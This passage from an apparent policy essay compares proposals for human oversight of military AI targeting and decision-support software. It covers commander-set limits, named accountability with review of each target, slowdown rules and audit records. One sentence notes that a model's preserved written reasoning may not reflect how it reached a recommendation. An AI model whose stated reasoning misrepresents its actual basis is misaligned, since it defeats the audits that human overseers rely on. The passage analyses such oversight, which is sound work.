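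Congress has focused mainly on how the military is organised. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the command would have its own budget and authority over operational tests, but that only the Senate text contains the provision. Hegseth has separately ordered a path to a similar command by October 2027. Putting the people who use these systems in charge of testing them could make the tests more realistic, but it could also make it harder to report that a system the command wants is not ready.

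### Three sets of proposals

Proposals for controlling decision-support systems differ in whom they ask to act and how binding the result would be.

| | Main control | Protection against careless approval | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use the software | Examinations for operators in lethal operations, and regular certification of units | Military practice |
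| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | One named person is accountable for each engagement | Careful review of every AI-generated target at every stage | An updated Directive 3000.09 and purchasing standards |
| Amoroso and colleagues | People must be in a position to judge whether the software's conclusions are true | Systems that slow down high-stakes decisions, and training in scepticism | A treaty or, failing that, national doctrine |

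CSET's proposal applies bounded delegation, or limits set in advance, to the use of a machine's advice. A commander could permit the vehicle software in open desert in summer and forbid it in towns or snow. A large advantage is that this requires no new law. The weakness is that the commander who sets the limits may have superiors who want more targets.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would set tighter limits on commanders, and the staff this would require can be estimated. American doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six phases. If a careful review takes ten minutes in each phase, each target takes an hour, so reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. A cell of 20 could review 160 targets a day. In their memo, they also ask developers to preserve the model's written reasoning so that others can audit it. That reasoning may not reflect how the model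 reached its recommendation, so investigators would need the source data as well.

Amoroso and colleagues start from the limits on duration, scope and scale that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. They reason that the main danger from a decision-support system is a distorted view of the situation, so people need to be able to judge whether its reports are true. They add that a longer review would not remove an officer's incentive to accept the software's advice, because she will personally take the blame if she overrides it and is wrong, but can blame the software if she accepts bad advice. They admit that a treaty is unlikely at present, given relations between the major powers and some states' withdrawal from the landmine ban.

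#### Rules for slowing down

Under the decision rule, slowing down makes sense where *L* is large and *D* is small. A command could require half an hour of review and independent confirmation for every building near a school, unless the occupants are firing at the command's troops. If 50 of 1,000 targets a day fall under this requirement, it takes 25 hours of staff time. The software could keep the "approve" button inactive until the reviewer has opened the original record. She might not read it, but the age of the ammunition-store entry would at least be in front of her. An enemy who learned of the requirement might put launchers beside schools to gain half an hour, and the exception for troops under fire would only partly solve that problem.

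A War on the Rocks article takes a more optimistic view of whether armed forces can have both speed and oversight. It proposes that a second AI continuously test each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Commanders would first need to measure whether the second AI corrects more decisions than it makes worse.

#### Records for an audit

A useful record would include what the software displayed, what the reviewer opened, which version was running, how old the data was, which recommendations people rejected, and what they later found at the site. CSET recommends that a responsible-AI officer in each unit document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents.

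Such records are one of the few ways to measure *q* and *h* in real operations, where conditions differ from those in the tests, though they come too late for anyone a mistaken strike has killed. For a delegated system, the records also have to include the limits, the evidence behind them and the name of the person who set or widened them. If the frigate's gun shoots down a friendly jet, investigators will find no approval for that shot, so they will need to know who chose 100 metres and 200 metres a second, and whether anyone had asked about jets with broken radios.
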